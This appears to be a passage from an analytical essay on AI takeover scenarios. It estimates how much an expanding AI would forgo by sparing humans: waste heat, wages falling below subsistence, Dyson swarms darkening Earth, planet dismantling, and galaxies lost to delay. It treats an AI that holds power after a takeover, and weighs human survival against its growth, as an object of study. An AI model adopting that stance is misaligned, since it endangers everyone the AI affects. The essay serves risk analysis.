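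The climate would become uncomfortable before the air became unbreathable. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil and gas add up to 6.4 × 10²³ joules, including much coal that nobody could mine profitably today. Burning all of it would use up about 4 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would reach about 0.8 per cent, nearly 20 times the present level and above the 0.5 per cent that many countries allow in workplaces. In practice the oceans would absorb much of it, which would make them more acidic and harm shellfish and corals. Soot, metals and other poisons might do more harm than any of this, but nobody has estimated how much an automated industry would produce.

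An AI could avoid most of this pollution by leaving fossil fuels in the ground. Binder estimates that this would raise the doubling time from about one year to nearly two, so industry would reach 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight about six years later. Filters on chimneys would slow growth much less, but they would not remove the heat.

If industry produced enough waste heat to bring Earth's surface to boiling point, heating and evaporating all the seawater would still take about 500 years, but people would need shelters long before then.

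### Moving industry off Earth

Balbi and Lingam describe three ways a technological species could avoid overheating its planet. It could stop increasing its energy use, reflect some incoming sunlight, or move its industry into space or onto lifeless worlds. An AI that wanted to grow would rule out the first option.

An AI could protect the biosphere from waste heat for a while by reflecting sunlight. To cancel waste heat equal to 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight, it would have to block about 1.4 per cent of the light. To cancel 10 per cent, it would have to block 14 per cent, which would leave crops, forests and plankton with that much less light. Blocking more than that would itself damage the biosphere.

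Moving industry off Earth early could delay an AI only a little. Suppose one AI stops expanding on Earth when its waste heat reaches 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight, and another continues for seven more doublings, by which point its waste heat would eventually boil the oceans. In every doubling time, each AI sends the same small share of its Earth industry into space, where it doubles as fast as it did on Earth. The second AI's later shipments are larger but have less time to multiply. In the long run, the second AI has about four and a half times as much industry in space, so the first reaches any given size a little over two doubling times later.

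That would be about two months for an industry that doubled every month and two years for one that doubled every year. It would be longer if industry grew more slowly in space than on Earth. Christiano's guess, closer to a month than a year, fits this example if industry takes between two weeks and six months to double. That is faster than Binder's estimate but possible on Forethought's.

There would be enough energy for the launches. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. If an industry running on 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight spent a tenth of its power on launches that were only 1 per cent efficient, it could still send up nearly 900 million tonnes a year. Whether an AI would accept the delay depends on how much it would lose with each month of waiting.

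### Losing out in the market

People could also lose their land and food without any attack or pollution, even if AIs obeyed property law and paid for everything they used. A maize farmer in Kenya who rents a field could be forced out because a data centre operator offered the landlord more.

Economists often answer this worry with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

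Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both countries then have the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs they wanted, and trading has saved Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five. The trade works because Freedonia gives up fewer hotdogs for each bun it makes than Sylvania does. Sylvania is slower at both jobs, but it is less far behind at making hotdogs.

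The principle shows that Sylvania is better off with trade than without it, but not that Sylvania's workers earn enough to eat. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes the workers exist, and that it didn't save horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. It also didn't protect Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than anything they had to sell.

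Suppose an AI can do a person's daily work with 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It won't pay the person more than that electricity is worth. But making the person's food with microbes takes about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so the wage would buy at most about 7 per cent of that food. The person would still gain by taking the job, but would starve without another source of food.

Robots could limit wages in the same way. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. If the robot lasted five years, it would cost about 70 cents an hour plus power and computing. A person competing with it would earn little more than $5.50 for an eight-hour day.

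The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Once computers can do all valuable work, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace a person, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages may keep rising if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task. Binder also expects demand for factory workers to rise early in the boom, so high wages at the start would not prove that wages would stay high.

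Land makes the problem worse because nobody can manufacture more of it. In a standard economic model where labour and land each receive a fixed share of income, if the number of workers, human or artificial, grows a thousandfold, a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land. A worker who could rent a hectare before could then rent 10 square metres. Growing enough maize for one person takes 290 square metres, and even the lamp-lit crops in BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1 took about 30 per person.

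Matthew Barnett (2025) made this kind of argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, and estimated a one-in-three chance that wages would fall that low within 20 years. He acknowledged that new technology could keep raising wages by making each worker more productive. People may also keep preferring human singers, priests and babysitters, as Binder notes, but those jobs would support workers only while someone with money wanted to hire them.

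### Living without wages

People with another source of income need not be poor even if wages are low. The landlord in Kenya would gain from the data centre, and a farmer who owned the field could refuse to sell or live well on the rent. Shares in companies that owned robots would also become far more valuable. Binder thinks everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation.

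Owners who spent part of their income would still fall behind AIs that reinvested everything. Suppose people and AIs each begin with half the world's capital. People spend half of what their capital produces, so it doubles every 20 months, while the AIs' capital doubles every year. After ten years, people's capital has grown 64-fold and the AIs' 1,024-fold, so people's share of the total has fallen from half to 6 per cent. People could buy far more manufactured goods than before, but AIs could outbid them for land. People who already owned the land they lived on would be much safer than those who planned to buy or rent it later.

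Many people own neither land nor shares, so they would depend on transfers from a government or from the AIs. Binder warns that governments might become less willing to pay. Rulers have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but an automated state would not. Governments that live on oil revenue can already ignore their people for a similar reason. Property owners would be vulnerable too, because a title to land is only worth something if whoever holds power respects it, and after a takeover the AI would hold power.

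The transfers would take a small and shrinking share of the economy. When industry used 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight, a 1.7 per cent tax on its energy would provide the 29 TW needed to feed everyone on microbial food and maintain present energy use. At 10 per cent, a tax of less than 0.2 per cent would be enough.

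## When Earth's sunlight and matter would be taken

An AI that ran short of room on Earth could build in space, where about two billion times as much sunlight is available as reaches Earth. Its solar collectors might eventually block the daylight that crops need, and it might mine away the whole planet. How soon either happened would depend on how fast it could build a swarm of collectors around the Sun (a Dyson swarm) and where it put them.

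The physicist Freeman Dyson made the idea of surrounding a star famous in 1960. In *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation*, he suggested that an industrial species would do this within a few thousand years, and that astronomers could look for the resulting heat. pv magazine traces the idea to a 1937 novel by Olaf Stapledon. A solid shell around a star would break under its own stresses, so engineers now prefer a swarm of separate objects.

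### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm. They wanted to show that a civilisation could easily send probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes it more puzzling that no aliens have visited us. The swarm would collect the energy for the launches, which would take up to six hours of the Sun's output.

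Armstrong and Sandberg propose building a swarm of solar collectors from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass became mirrors covering that sphere, each square metre could weigh 3.92 kg, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a stiffer frame.

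The plan is fast because the collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches the mines as usable power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. Half the material is good enough for collectors, which take five years to make and move into orbit.

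These assumptions roughly reproduce the result. One square kilometre of mirror at Mercury's distance catches 9.1 × 10⁹ W. A thirtieth of that power, 3 × 10⁸ W, launches 34 kg into space every second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that mass makes about 680 square kilometres of new mirror. If each five-year cycle multiplies the swarm by 680, six cycles (30 years) produce more mirror than the whole sphere needs. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, where collectors start work as they arrive, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

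Making the first solar array a hundred times smaller would add only three or four years. The processing time matters much more. If it fell from five years to one, each cycle would multiply the swarm by about 136, and the swarm would be complete after eight cycles, or eight years.

However, the calculation treats energy as the only limit, assuming that factories always keep up. Growing 680-fold in five years is far faster than doubling every year, which gives a 32-fold increase. At the yearly doubling that *The industrial explosion* predicts for robot factories using present technology, a swarm that began with one square kilometre would need 55 years. An AI with a large industry on Earth could start with much more, and better technology could shorten the doubling time. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Damon Binder has designed a simple solar power system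 that robots could double in weeks, but almost nobody else has studied how long advanced AI would need for projects like these.

Plans based on human industry are much slower. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes Mars as a building site because it is easier to reach and work on, although sunlight there is about fifteen times weaker than at Mercury. In the published version, *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, the Martian swarm would supply 18.35 TW within fifty years, equal to the world's power consumption in 2019. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output, far too little for anyone on Earth to notice.

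### Melting mines and colliding mirrors

The most serious objection to the 31-year figure is that Mercury would melt. Most of the power that the swarm beams to the mines ends up as heat, which Mercury can lose only by radiating it from its surface. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the Sun's whole output would heat the surface to about 97,000 K. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the mines would receive far less power, an average of 1.4 × 10²³ W during the last four years. If nine tenths of it became heat, the surface would still reach about 13,000 K, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface.

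The table shows how long the job would take if the AI kept Mercury below various temperatures. The third column assumes that half the power lifts material and half becomes heat. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that a tenth of the power lifts material. The figures in both columns don't account for the planet shrinking.

| Highest surface temperature | What happens above it | Half becomes heat | Nine tenths becomes heat |
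|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | the most heat-resistant known material melts | 50 years | 470 years |
| 3,000 K | iron and rock boil | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K | iron and rock melt | 840 years | 7,600 years |

Thinner mirrors would remove most of this delay. If each square metre weighed 39 grams instead of 3.92 kg, the AI would need only a hundredth of Mercury, and lifting it would take about 1.7 per cent of the energy needed for the whole planet. At 2,000 K, this would take 14 years if half the power became heat and about 130 years if nine tenths did. The films that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be even lighter, not counting their frames. Heat is therefore a strong argument against dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but it is a much weaker argument against building a swarm in a few decades.

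The collectors would need steering for as long as the swarm existed to avoid collisions, though Armstrong and Sandberg expect the course corrections to be minor. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) calculates that in a full, unsteered swarm with random orbits, a collector would typically go about a sixth of an orbit before another hit it, or about two weeks at Mercury's distance. The fragments would move fast enough to smash other collectors, so the destruction would speed up. Lacki estimates that this cascade could take about two days in a full swarm at Earth's distance.

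### When Earth would notice

Earth would lose almost none of its light until Mercury was gone. Lifting all of Mercury's matter against the planet's gravity takes 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. The collectors use only a thirtieth of the light they catch for lifting, so they have to catch 39 hours of the Sun's total output. Over the last four years of dismantling Mercury, that averages about 0.1% of the Sun's light.

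Most of the mirrors would reach their orbits after Mercury is gone, because processing takes five years. Once the cycles overlap enough for growth to be smooth, the assumptions imply that the swarm grows about 2.7-fold a year. If Mercury disappears in year 31, the collectors would cover less than 1 per cent of the sphere that year, about 5 per cent in year 33, 14 per cent in year 34, 37 per cent in year 35 and all of it in year 36. Earth lies outside the swarm, so it would lose the same share of its sunlight.

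Satellites would detect the change first. The Sun's brightness normally varies by about 0.1 per cent over its 11-year cycle, so a steady decline of 1 per cent would be obvious to astronomers. Farmers might not notice for another year or two, and by then they would have about three years of daylight left. If the swarm only doubled each year, sunlight would take six to seven years to fall from 99 per cent of normal to none.

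### The price of a gap

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could otherwise collect if it left a hole in its Dyson shell so that Earth received light "not transformed to infrared". This figure is correct if the AI captures all the light that passes through the hole and misses Earth.

But a hole covering only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth with about a thirty-thousandth of its normal sunlight, because people would see only a speck of the Sun's surface through it. That figure comes from treating the Sun as a point, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole face, in a narrowing beam that is still about 860,000 km across at Mercury's distance. A hole that wide takes up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, 30,000 times the usual figure. As a share of Bernard Arnault's fortune,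 that is $2.3 million instead of $77.

Most of the light through the larger hole would miss Earth. Additional collectors could catch it, but they would have to be well beyond Earth's orbit to avoid heating the planet's night side. Less light would also be lost if the main swarm were closer to Earth's orbit, because the beam is narrower there.

The hole would have to follow Earth around the Sun, while collectors at Mercury's distance would orbit every 88 days. The simplest method would be to turn each collector edge-on whenever it crossed the line between the Sun and Earth. A collector in Earth's orbital plane would cross that line every 116 days and stay edge-on for six or seven hours. The AI would have to steer every collector continuously anyway, so this would add little work.

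Alternatively, the AI could keep a ring of the swarm permanently empty, so that no collectors had to turn. The ring would take up 0.7 per cent of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of it if the Sun were a point. But collectors in ordinary orbits could not leave the ring empty, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice. Only collectors that hovered on the pressure of sunlight could stay out of it, and they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre.

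The AI could also block all the sunlight and send some back. Flat mirrors wouldn't save much, because reflected sunlight spreads out as widely as direct sunlight. Lasers would work better because their beams are narrow. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes such a system for a civilisation that wants to stay on Earth as the Sun grows too bright. Fusion reactors floating in the gas giants would power a laser array 15 km wide, tuned to the colours of natural sunlight without the harmful ultraviolet. Relay stations ahead of Earth and behind it in its orbit would keep the beam on target and preserve day and night.

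A swarm could power the same lasers. If it turned a third of its light into electricity and the lasers turned half of that into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take six times the power Earth intercepts, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Plants use only visible light, which carries a little over two fifths of the energy in sunlight, so replacing only that part would take about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output.

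| Way of keeping Earth lit | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| A gap, with all light that misses Earth caught elsewhere | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Lasers that replace visible light | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lasers that replace all sunlight | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A moving gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| An empty ring at Mercury's distance | 7 × 10⁻³ |

For a swarm at Mercury's distance, lasers would therefore use thousands of times less light than a simple gap. The usual figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output is a minimum that an AI could reach only with a suitable design. A badly designed swarm would have to give up more, so an AI willing to give up only a billionth of its energy might let Earth go dark. People would also depend on the AI to keep steering its collectors or aiming its lasers for as long as they lived on Earth.

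### Whether Earth would freeze

Surrounding the Sun with collectors would take Earth's daylight, but not necessarily its heat. Nate Soares argues that it would freeze the biosphere, but collectors that power computers turn all the energy they catch into heat, which they must radiate away or melt. In the energy balance in *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026), a complete sphere gives off exactly as much power as its star. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiates equally in all directions, Earth still receives the same 1,361 W on each square metre that faces it.

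The collectors would give off almost entirely infrared light, because they would be much cooler than the Sun. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a temperature of 300 K for a sphere 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Temperature falls with the square root of the distance, so a sphere at Mercury's distance would be at about 630 K and shine most strongly at a wavelength of 4.6 micrometres. Less than a ten-billionth of its energy would be visible light, so the stars would look brighter than the swarm.

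Photosynthesis would therefore fail first. As the swarm grew, crops would lose light in proportion to its coverage, while the total power reaching Earth stayed the same. People would run out of food long before air. If every living thing died and rotted, the decay would use up only about 0.1 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Survivors with enough electricity could still eat microbial food or crops grown under lamps.

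The surface temperature is harder to predict. Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of this infrared, which would tend to warm it. However, carbon dioxide and water vapour would absorb much of the infrared high in the atmosphere, weakening the greenhouse effect. If all the heat arrived at the top of the atmosphere, the surface might settle near 5 °C, compared with 15 °C today. A firmer estimate would require a climate model.

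For Earth's average surface temperature to fall to 0 °C, the planet would have to lose about a fifth of the power it receives from the Sun, because a planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the power it absorbs. An AI could cause this by storing energy or sending it out of the solar system. If it exported the third of the Sun's light that Armstrong and Sandberg expect collectors to turn into useful power, the remaining two thirds would leave Earth at about −13 °C.

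Launching probes might not take enough sunlight to freeze all of Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs hours of the Sun's output for 30-gram machines, but up to 11,400 years' worth for 500-tonne ones. During the longer campaign, half of the useful power would leave with the probes and the rest would become heat. Earth would then lose a sixth of the power it receives and cool to an average of about 2 °C. Large regions would freeze, but the tropics might not.

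An AI could also freeze Earth by pointing its radiators away from it. If the collectors released most of their heat above and below the plane in which the planets orbit, little would reach Earth. If no heat arrived at all, the top 75 metres of the sea would cool to freezing point in roughly a year, and land would freeze much sooner. Soares's conclusion is possible, but it depends on what the AI does with the energy as well as on whether it surrounds the Sun.

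A swarm outside Earth's orbit would have the opposite effect. Earth would keep its sunlight, and the collectors would radiate extra heat at it from all around. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effect for a sphere made of solar cells. According to pv magazine, cells at Earth's distance would run at about 400 K and could convert at most 25 per cent of the light. Solar cells work best when cool, and cooler cells need a larger sphere, so Peters looked beyond Earth's orbit. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, he found that a complete sphere there would heat Earth by 140 K, enough to boil the oceans.

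Peters also found a compromise, a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, with collectors over 22 per cent of its area. It would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, nearly a trillion times humanity's present energy use, and warm Earth by less than 3 K. That warming is comparable to many forecasts of present climate change, but it is survivable. An AI that wanted all of the Sun's output would have to give up most of it to use this design, whereas with a swarm inside Earth's orbit it could keep Earth lit by giving up about a billionth of that output.

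### Why small bodies come first

An AI would have little reason to take Earth apart just to collect sunlight, because the asteroid belt could supply enough matter for the solar collectors if most of its material were usable. At 39 grams per square metre, a complete swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh 1.6 × 10²¹ kg, while the asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg.

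Heavier designs would need material from planets. Peters's partial sphere would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about enough to cover it with a layer as thick as today's solar cells. If rock makes up 30 per cent of Mercury, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and a quarter of that rock is silicon, Mercury's rock holds only a fifth of the silicon needed, while Earth's holds several times the amount needed. An AI might also want matter for computers, radiators and shielding, with no obvious limit to how much it could use.

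The energy needed to take a planet apart depends on its gravity. Harry lists the energy needed to throw one kilogram off each body in the solar system. Multiplying this by the body's mass and by three fifths gives the energy needed to take the whole body apart. The factor of three fifths accounts for gravity weakening as the body shrinks, which makes later kilograms easier to lift.

| Body | Energy per kilogram at the surface, millions of joules | Energy to take it apart, as time at the Sun's full output |
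|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 9 | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 13 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 54 | 5 days |
| Earth | 63 | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 1,800 | 170 years |

Dyson's estimate for Jupiter was 800 years, but he included rearranging the pieces.

Dismantling Earth would yield 18 times as much matter as dismantling Mercury but take about 130 times the energy, or seven times as much per kilogram. Asteroids would take almost no energy per kilogram. Smaller bodies could also be dismantled faster, because the energy needed falls with the fifth power of the width, while the surface that radiates heat falls only with the square. At a fixed surface temperature, a body 100 times narrower than Mercury could be dismantled a million times faster. An AI that wanted matter quickly would start with asteroids and small moons and leave Earth until late.

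The smaller bodies would not last long, though. By Harry's figures, all the rocky and icy bodies out to the Kuiper belt beyond Neptune, apart from Earth and Venus, add up to about a quarter of Earth's mass. Earth holds nearly half of all the rock and ice within that distance. The Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets, may hold three times Earth's mass, but it starts more than 60 times as far away as Neptune and is spread extremely thinly.

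A complete swarm would collect enough energy in a week to take Earth apart if none were wasted. Waste heat would make the work take much longer, about 16,000 years if half the power became heat and Earth's surface were kept at 2,000 K. People would die at the beginning, because the AI would have to work from the surface down. If it kept the waste heat to 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight to protect the climate, removing the planet would take about four billion years. The AI would therefore have no practical way to use most of Earth's matter while people lived on the planet. People could survive the mining only in habitats elsewhere, which would need far less matter.

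### Taking the Sun apart

The Sun holds far more material than all the planets combined. About 1.4 per cent of its mass is elements heavier than helium, roughly 4,700 times the mass of Earth. An AI with access to that supply would gain little by mining Earth.

A patient AI might also want to stop the Sun from burning, so that it could store the hydrogen and burn it over trillions of years. The Sun turns more than four million tonnes of matter into light every second, whether or not anyone uses the light. Even dividing the Sun into several smaller stars would make its fuel last longer, because smaller stars burn far more slowly. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 3,300 times as much energy as lifting it off the Sun takes.

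Engineers call the removal of matter from a star *star lifting*. In one version, collectors focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until gas escapes. Harry gives the energy needed as 20,000 million joules per kilogram, but the Sun's escape speed of 618 km per second implies about 190,000 million. At the higher figure, taking the whole Sun apart would take as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years. To finish in 10,000 years, an AI would need fusion reactors producing thousands of times the Sun's power, and would have to get rid of their heat.

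The Sun is a poor substitute for Earth in the early stages. Lifting enough solar gas to obtain one Earth mass of heavier elements would take nearly 7,000 years of the Sun's full output. If the AI could separate the heavier elements first and lift only those, it would still need 94 years of that output. Taking the same mass of rock from Earth would need only a week of it. An AI in a hurry would therefore use up the rocky planets long before the Sun could replace them, but one willing to wait could leave Earth alone.

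Slow star lifting would help people on Earth, because the Sun is gradually getting brighter and will eventually make Earth too hot for life. Harry simulated removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, which would use about 1 per cent of the Sun's output. In the simulation, Earth stayed in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) finds that removing matter at the rate that keeps the sunlight on Earth constant could extend the Sun's main hydrogen-burning life by 6 to 10 billion years. But at Harry's rate, removing the whole Sun would take 40 billion years, so an AI that wanted the matter soon would remove it much faster.

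Fast star lifting would leave Earth cold and dark even if no collector blocked its light. As the Sun lost mass, its gravity would weaken and Earth's orbit would widen. With half the Sun's mass gone, Earth would be twice as far away. A star half as massive as the Sun gives off about 4 per cent as much light, so Earth would receive about 1 per cent of its present sunlight, even through a gap in the swarm.

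People could then stay on Earth only with artificial light, which hydrogen from the Sun could power. If reactors and lasers together turned a sixth of the fusion energy into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would use about 1.7 tonnes of hydrogen a second. Over ten billion years, that would use 5 × 10²⁰ kg, about half the mass of the largest asteroid and less than a billionth of the mass of the Sun.

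## What waiting for humans would cost an expanding AI

An AI that kept people alive would give up only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but it might also start expanding later. If it wanted to settle other galaxies, the delay would matter far more than the energy. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that this delay is probably the dominant effect on an AI's resources.

### Why time outweighs energy

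In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars lie within reach of a civilisation that sets out now. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nearly 6,000 stars move out of reach every second, even on the lower estimate.

In the best case, leaving Earth its sunlight would deprive an expanding AI of less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. If the Sun counts as an average star, the AI would lose as much by starting its expansion a tenth of a trillionth of a second late. Giving up the whole Sun would be equivalent to a delay of less than a fifth of a millisecond.

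For an AI that would never leave the solar system, however, a short delay would matter less than giving up Earth's share of sunlight. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so an AI that started a month late would forgo about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the remaining sunlight. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, which is as much as the AI would lose by starting about 27 months late.

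### Galaxies that slip out of reach

The space between distant galaxies expands while a probe travels, so its destination recedes. Even light that leaves today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. This limit exists only if the expansion accelerates, as *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains. Ord puts it 16.5 billion light years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it.

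A signal that leaves a year later gets one light year less far, measured in today's distances. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small cut in the radius removes three times as large a share of the volume:

3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. The share lost is almost the same for slower probes, because a probe at half the speed of light can reach half as far and loses half a light year of range for each year of delay.

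Other writers count fewer galaxies. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the yearly loss at about 160 billion stars, enough for one large galaxy. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gives a total of 4 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could reach the same number of bright galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light, while Ord also counts fainter ones. If Nesov's total shrank each year by the fraction Ord gives, it would lose one galaxy every 16 months, rather than every few years as Nesov estimates.

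Ord's calculation assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. Recent results from DESI, a survey that maps the positions of galaxies, suggest that it may change over time. *Illuminating the Physics of Cosmic Origin and Evolution* (2026) notes that if later work confirms this, it would rule out the standard model that Ord uses. The question is still open. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in a universe with constant dark energy, and one of them inferred values like DESI's because matter was spread unevenly.

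If dark energy changes but the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord expects roughly similar results. A horizon 10 per cent farther away would reduce the yearly loss by about 9 per cent. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there would be no horizon, so a delay would not put any galaxy permanently out of reach. If dark energy grew denser, the expansion could tear everything apart within a finite time, and an AI would have more reason to hurry.

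### From hours to years

The table applies the yearly loss of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the delays that Christiano and Greenblatt suggest.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Christiano, for MIRI-style views ("hours or days") |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | the same |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Christiano's own guess; Greenblatt's probable maximum for keeping people alive |
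| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Greenblatt's "very likely" maximum |
| 3 years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Greenblatt's maximum for sparing Earth |

All of these are below a billionth, so Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth" is correct if his estimates of the delays are. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years.

The losses are still enormous in absolute terms. By Freethink's figure, a month's delay would put 13 billion stars out of reach, more than one for every living person. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the relative loss is what matters. An AI that gave people even a ten-billionth of the weight it gave everything else could accept waiting more than six months.

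Other choices, such as probe speed, would affect the total much more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, compared with 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. Sandberg (*Space races*, 2018) finds that on a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes about a billionth faster. An AI might therefore spend years improving its probes anyway, and sheltering people during those years would add no delay if it did not slow the work.

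Stars would also burn fuel while the AI waited. Ord thinks this loss may be insignificant, because stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. Matter that falls into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so the lost starlight would matter little to an AI that could use that energy.

### What would take the time

Moving people need not cause a long delay if the shelters are near their homes. By rough arithmetic, moving 8.3 billion people in 30 days means moving about 280 million a day, which 1.1 million buses could do if each carried 50 people five times a day.

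Building the shelters would take longer. Underground shelters at 50 tonnes per person would need about 400 billion tonnes of material, roughly what the world now extracts in four years. They would also need 29 TW of electricity for microbial food and other uses. Suppose the AI's output of materials grows in proportion to its energy use, and its industry doubles every year.

If the AI built the shelters when its industry used 100 TW, about five times today's total, the materials would take ten months of its output. Setting aside 29 TW would leave 71 per cent of its industry to keep growing, which would delay it by half a doubling, or six months. The total delay would be about 16 months.

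If the AI waited until its industry used 1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, the materials would take about 17 days' output and the electricity would delay it by nine days. The total of 26 days is close to Greenblatt's guess, but the AI would have to keep its industry off people's fields until then.

Sparing Earth would mean building most of the factories elsewhere. In the earlier example, an AI that capped its industry on Earth at 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight fell a little over two doublings behind. With this delay, the AI would lose about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies if its industry doubled every month, and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it doubled every year.

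None of these delays would compound. An AI that lost half its industry would fall one doubling time behind, and would still be that far behind when it finished its swarm and launched its probes.

### Impatient AIs

An AI that discounts the future values a resource less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, something that arrives next year is worth 95 per cent of the same thing now. If keeping people alive postponed everything the AI wanted by a month, it would lose

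1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.0043,

or 0.43 per cent of the total value. That is nearly 300 million times the share of galaxies that a month's delay puts out of reach. An AI with this discount rate that was willing to give up a thousandth of what it valued for people would wait only about a week.

An AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would care very little about other galaxies, because anything a thousand years away would be worth almost nothing to it. It would care most about the first few decades of growth, when people would be most in its way.

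A much lower discount rate, 0.0012 per cent a year, would reach the threshold for Greenblatt's exception for impatient AIs, which applies when a month's delay reduces value by more than a millionth. Christiano also lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*.

Danger can make a patient AI behave the same way. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything while it remained in one solar system, waiting a month would reduce its expected gain by about 0.08 per cent. But Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in five billion.

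### AIs in a race

Even a short pause could put an AI far behind in the kind of race between AIs that Christiano worries about most. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries, and one stops growing for a month to protect people while the other carries on. If industry doubles every year, the AI that paused ends up about 6 per cent smaller than its rival (2^(−1/12) ≈ 0.94). If industry doubles every month, it ends up half the size.

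| Length of pause | Yearly doubling | Monthly doubling | Weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2% smaller | 2% smaller | 9% smaller |
| 1 month | 6% smaller | 50% smaller | 95% smaller |
| 1 year | 50% smaller | 99.98% smaller | almost nothing by comparison |

Faster growth therefore reduces the loss to AIs as a group, because it shortens the time needed to build shelters. But it also increases how much an AI loses with each day of waiting if its rival doesn't wait.

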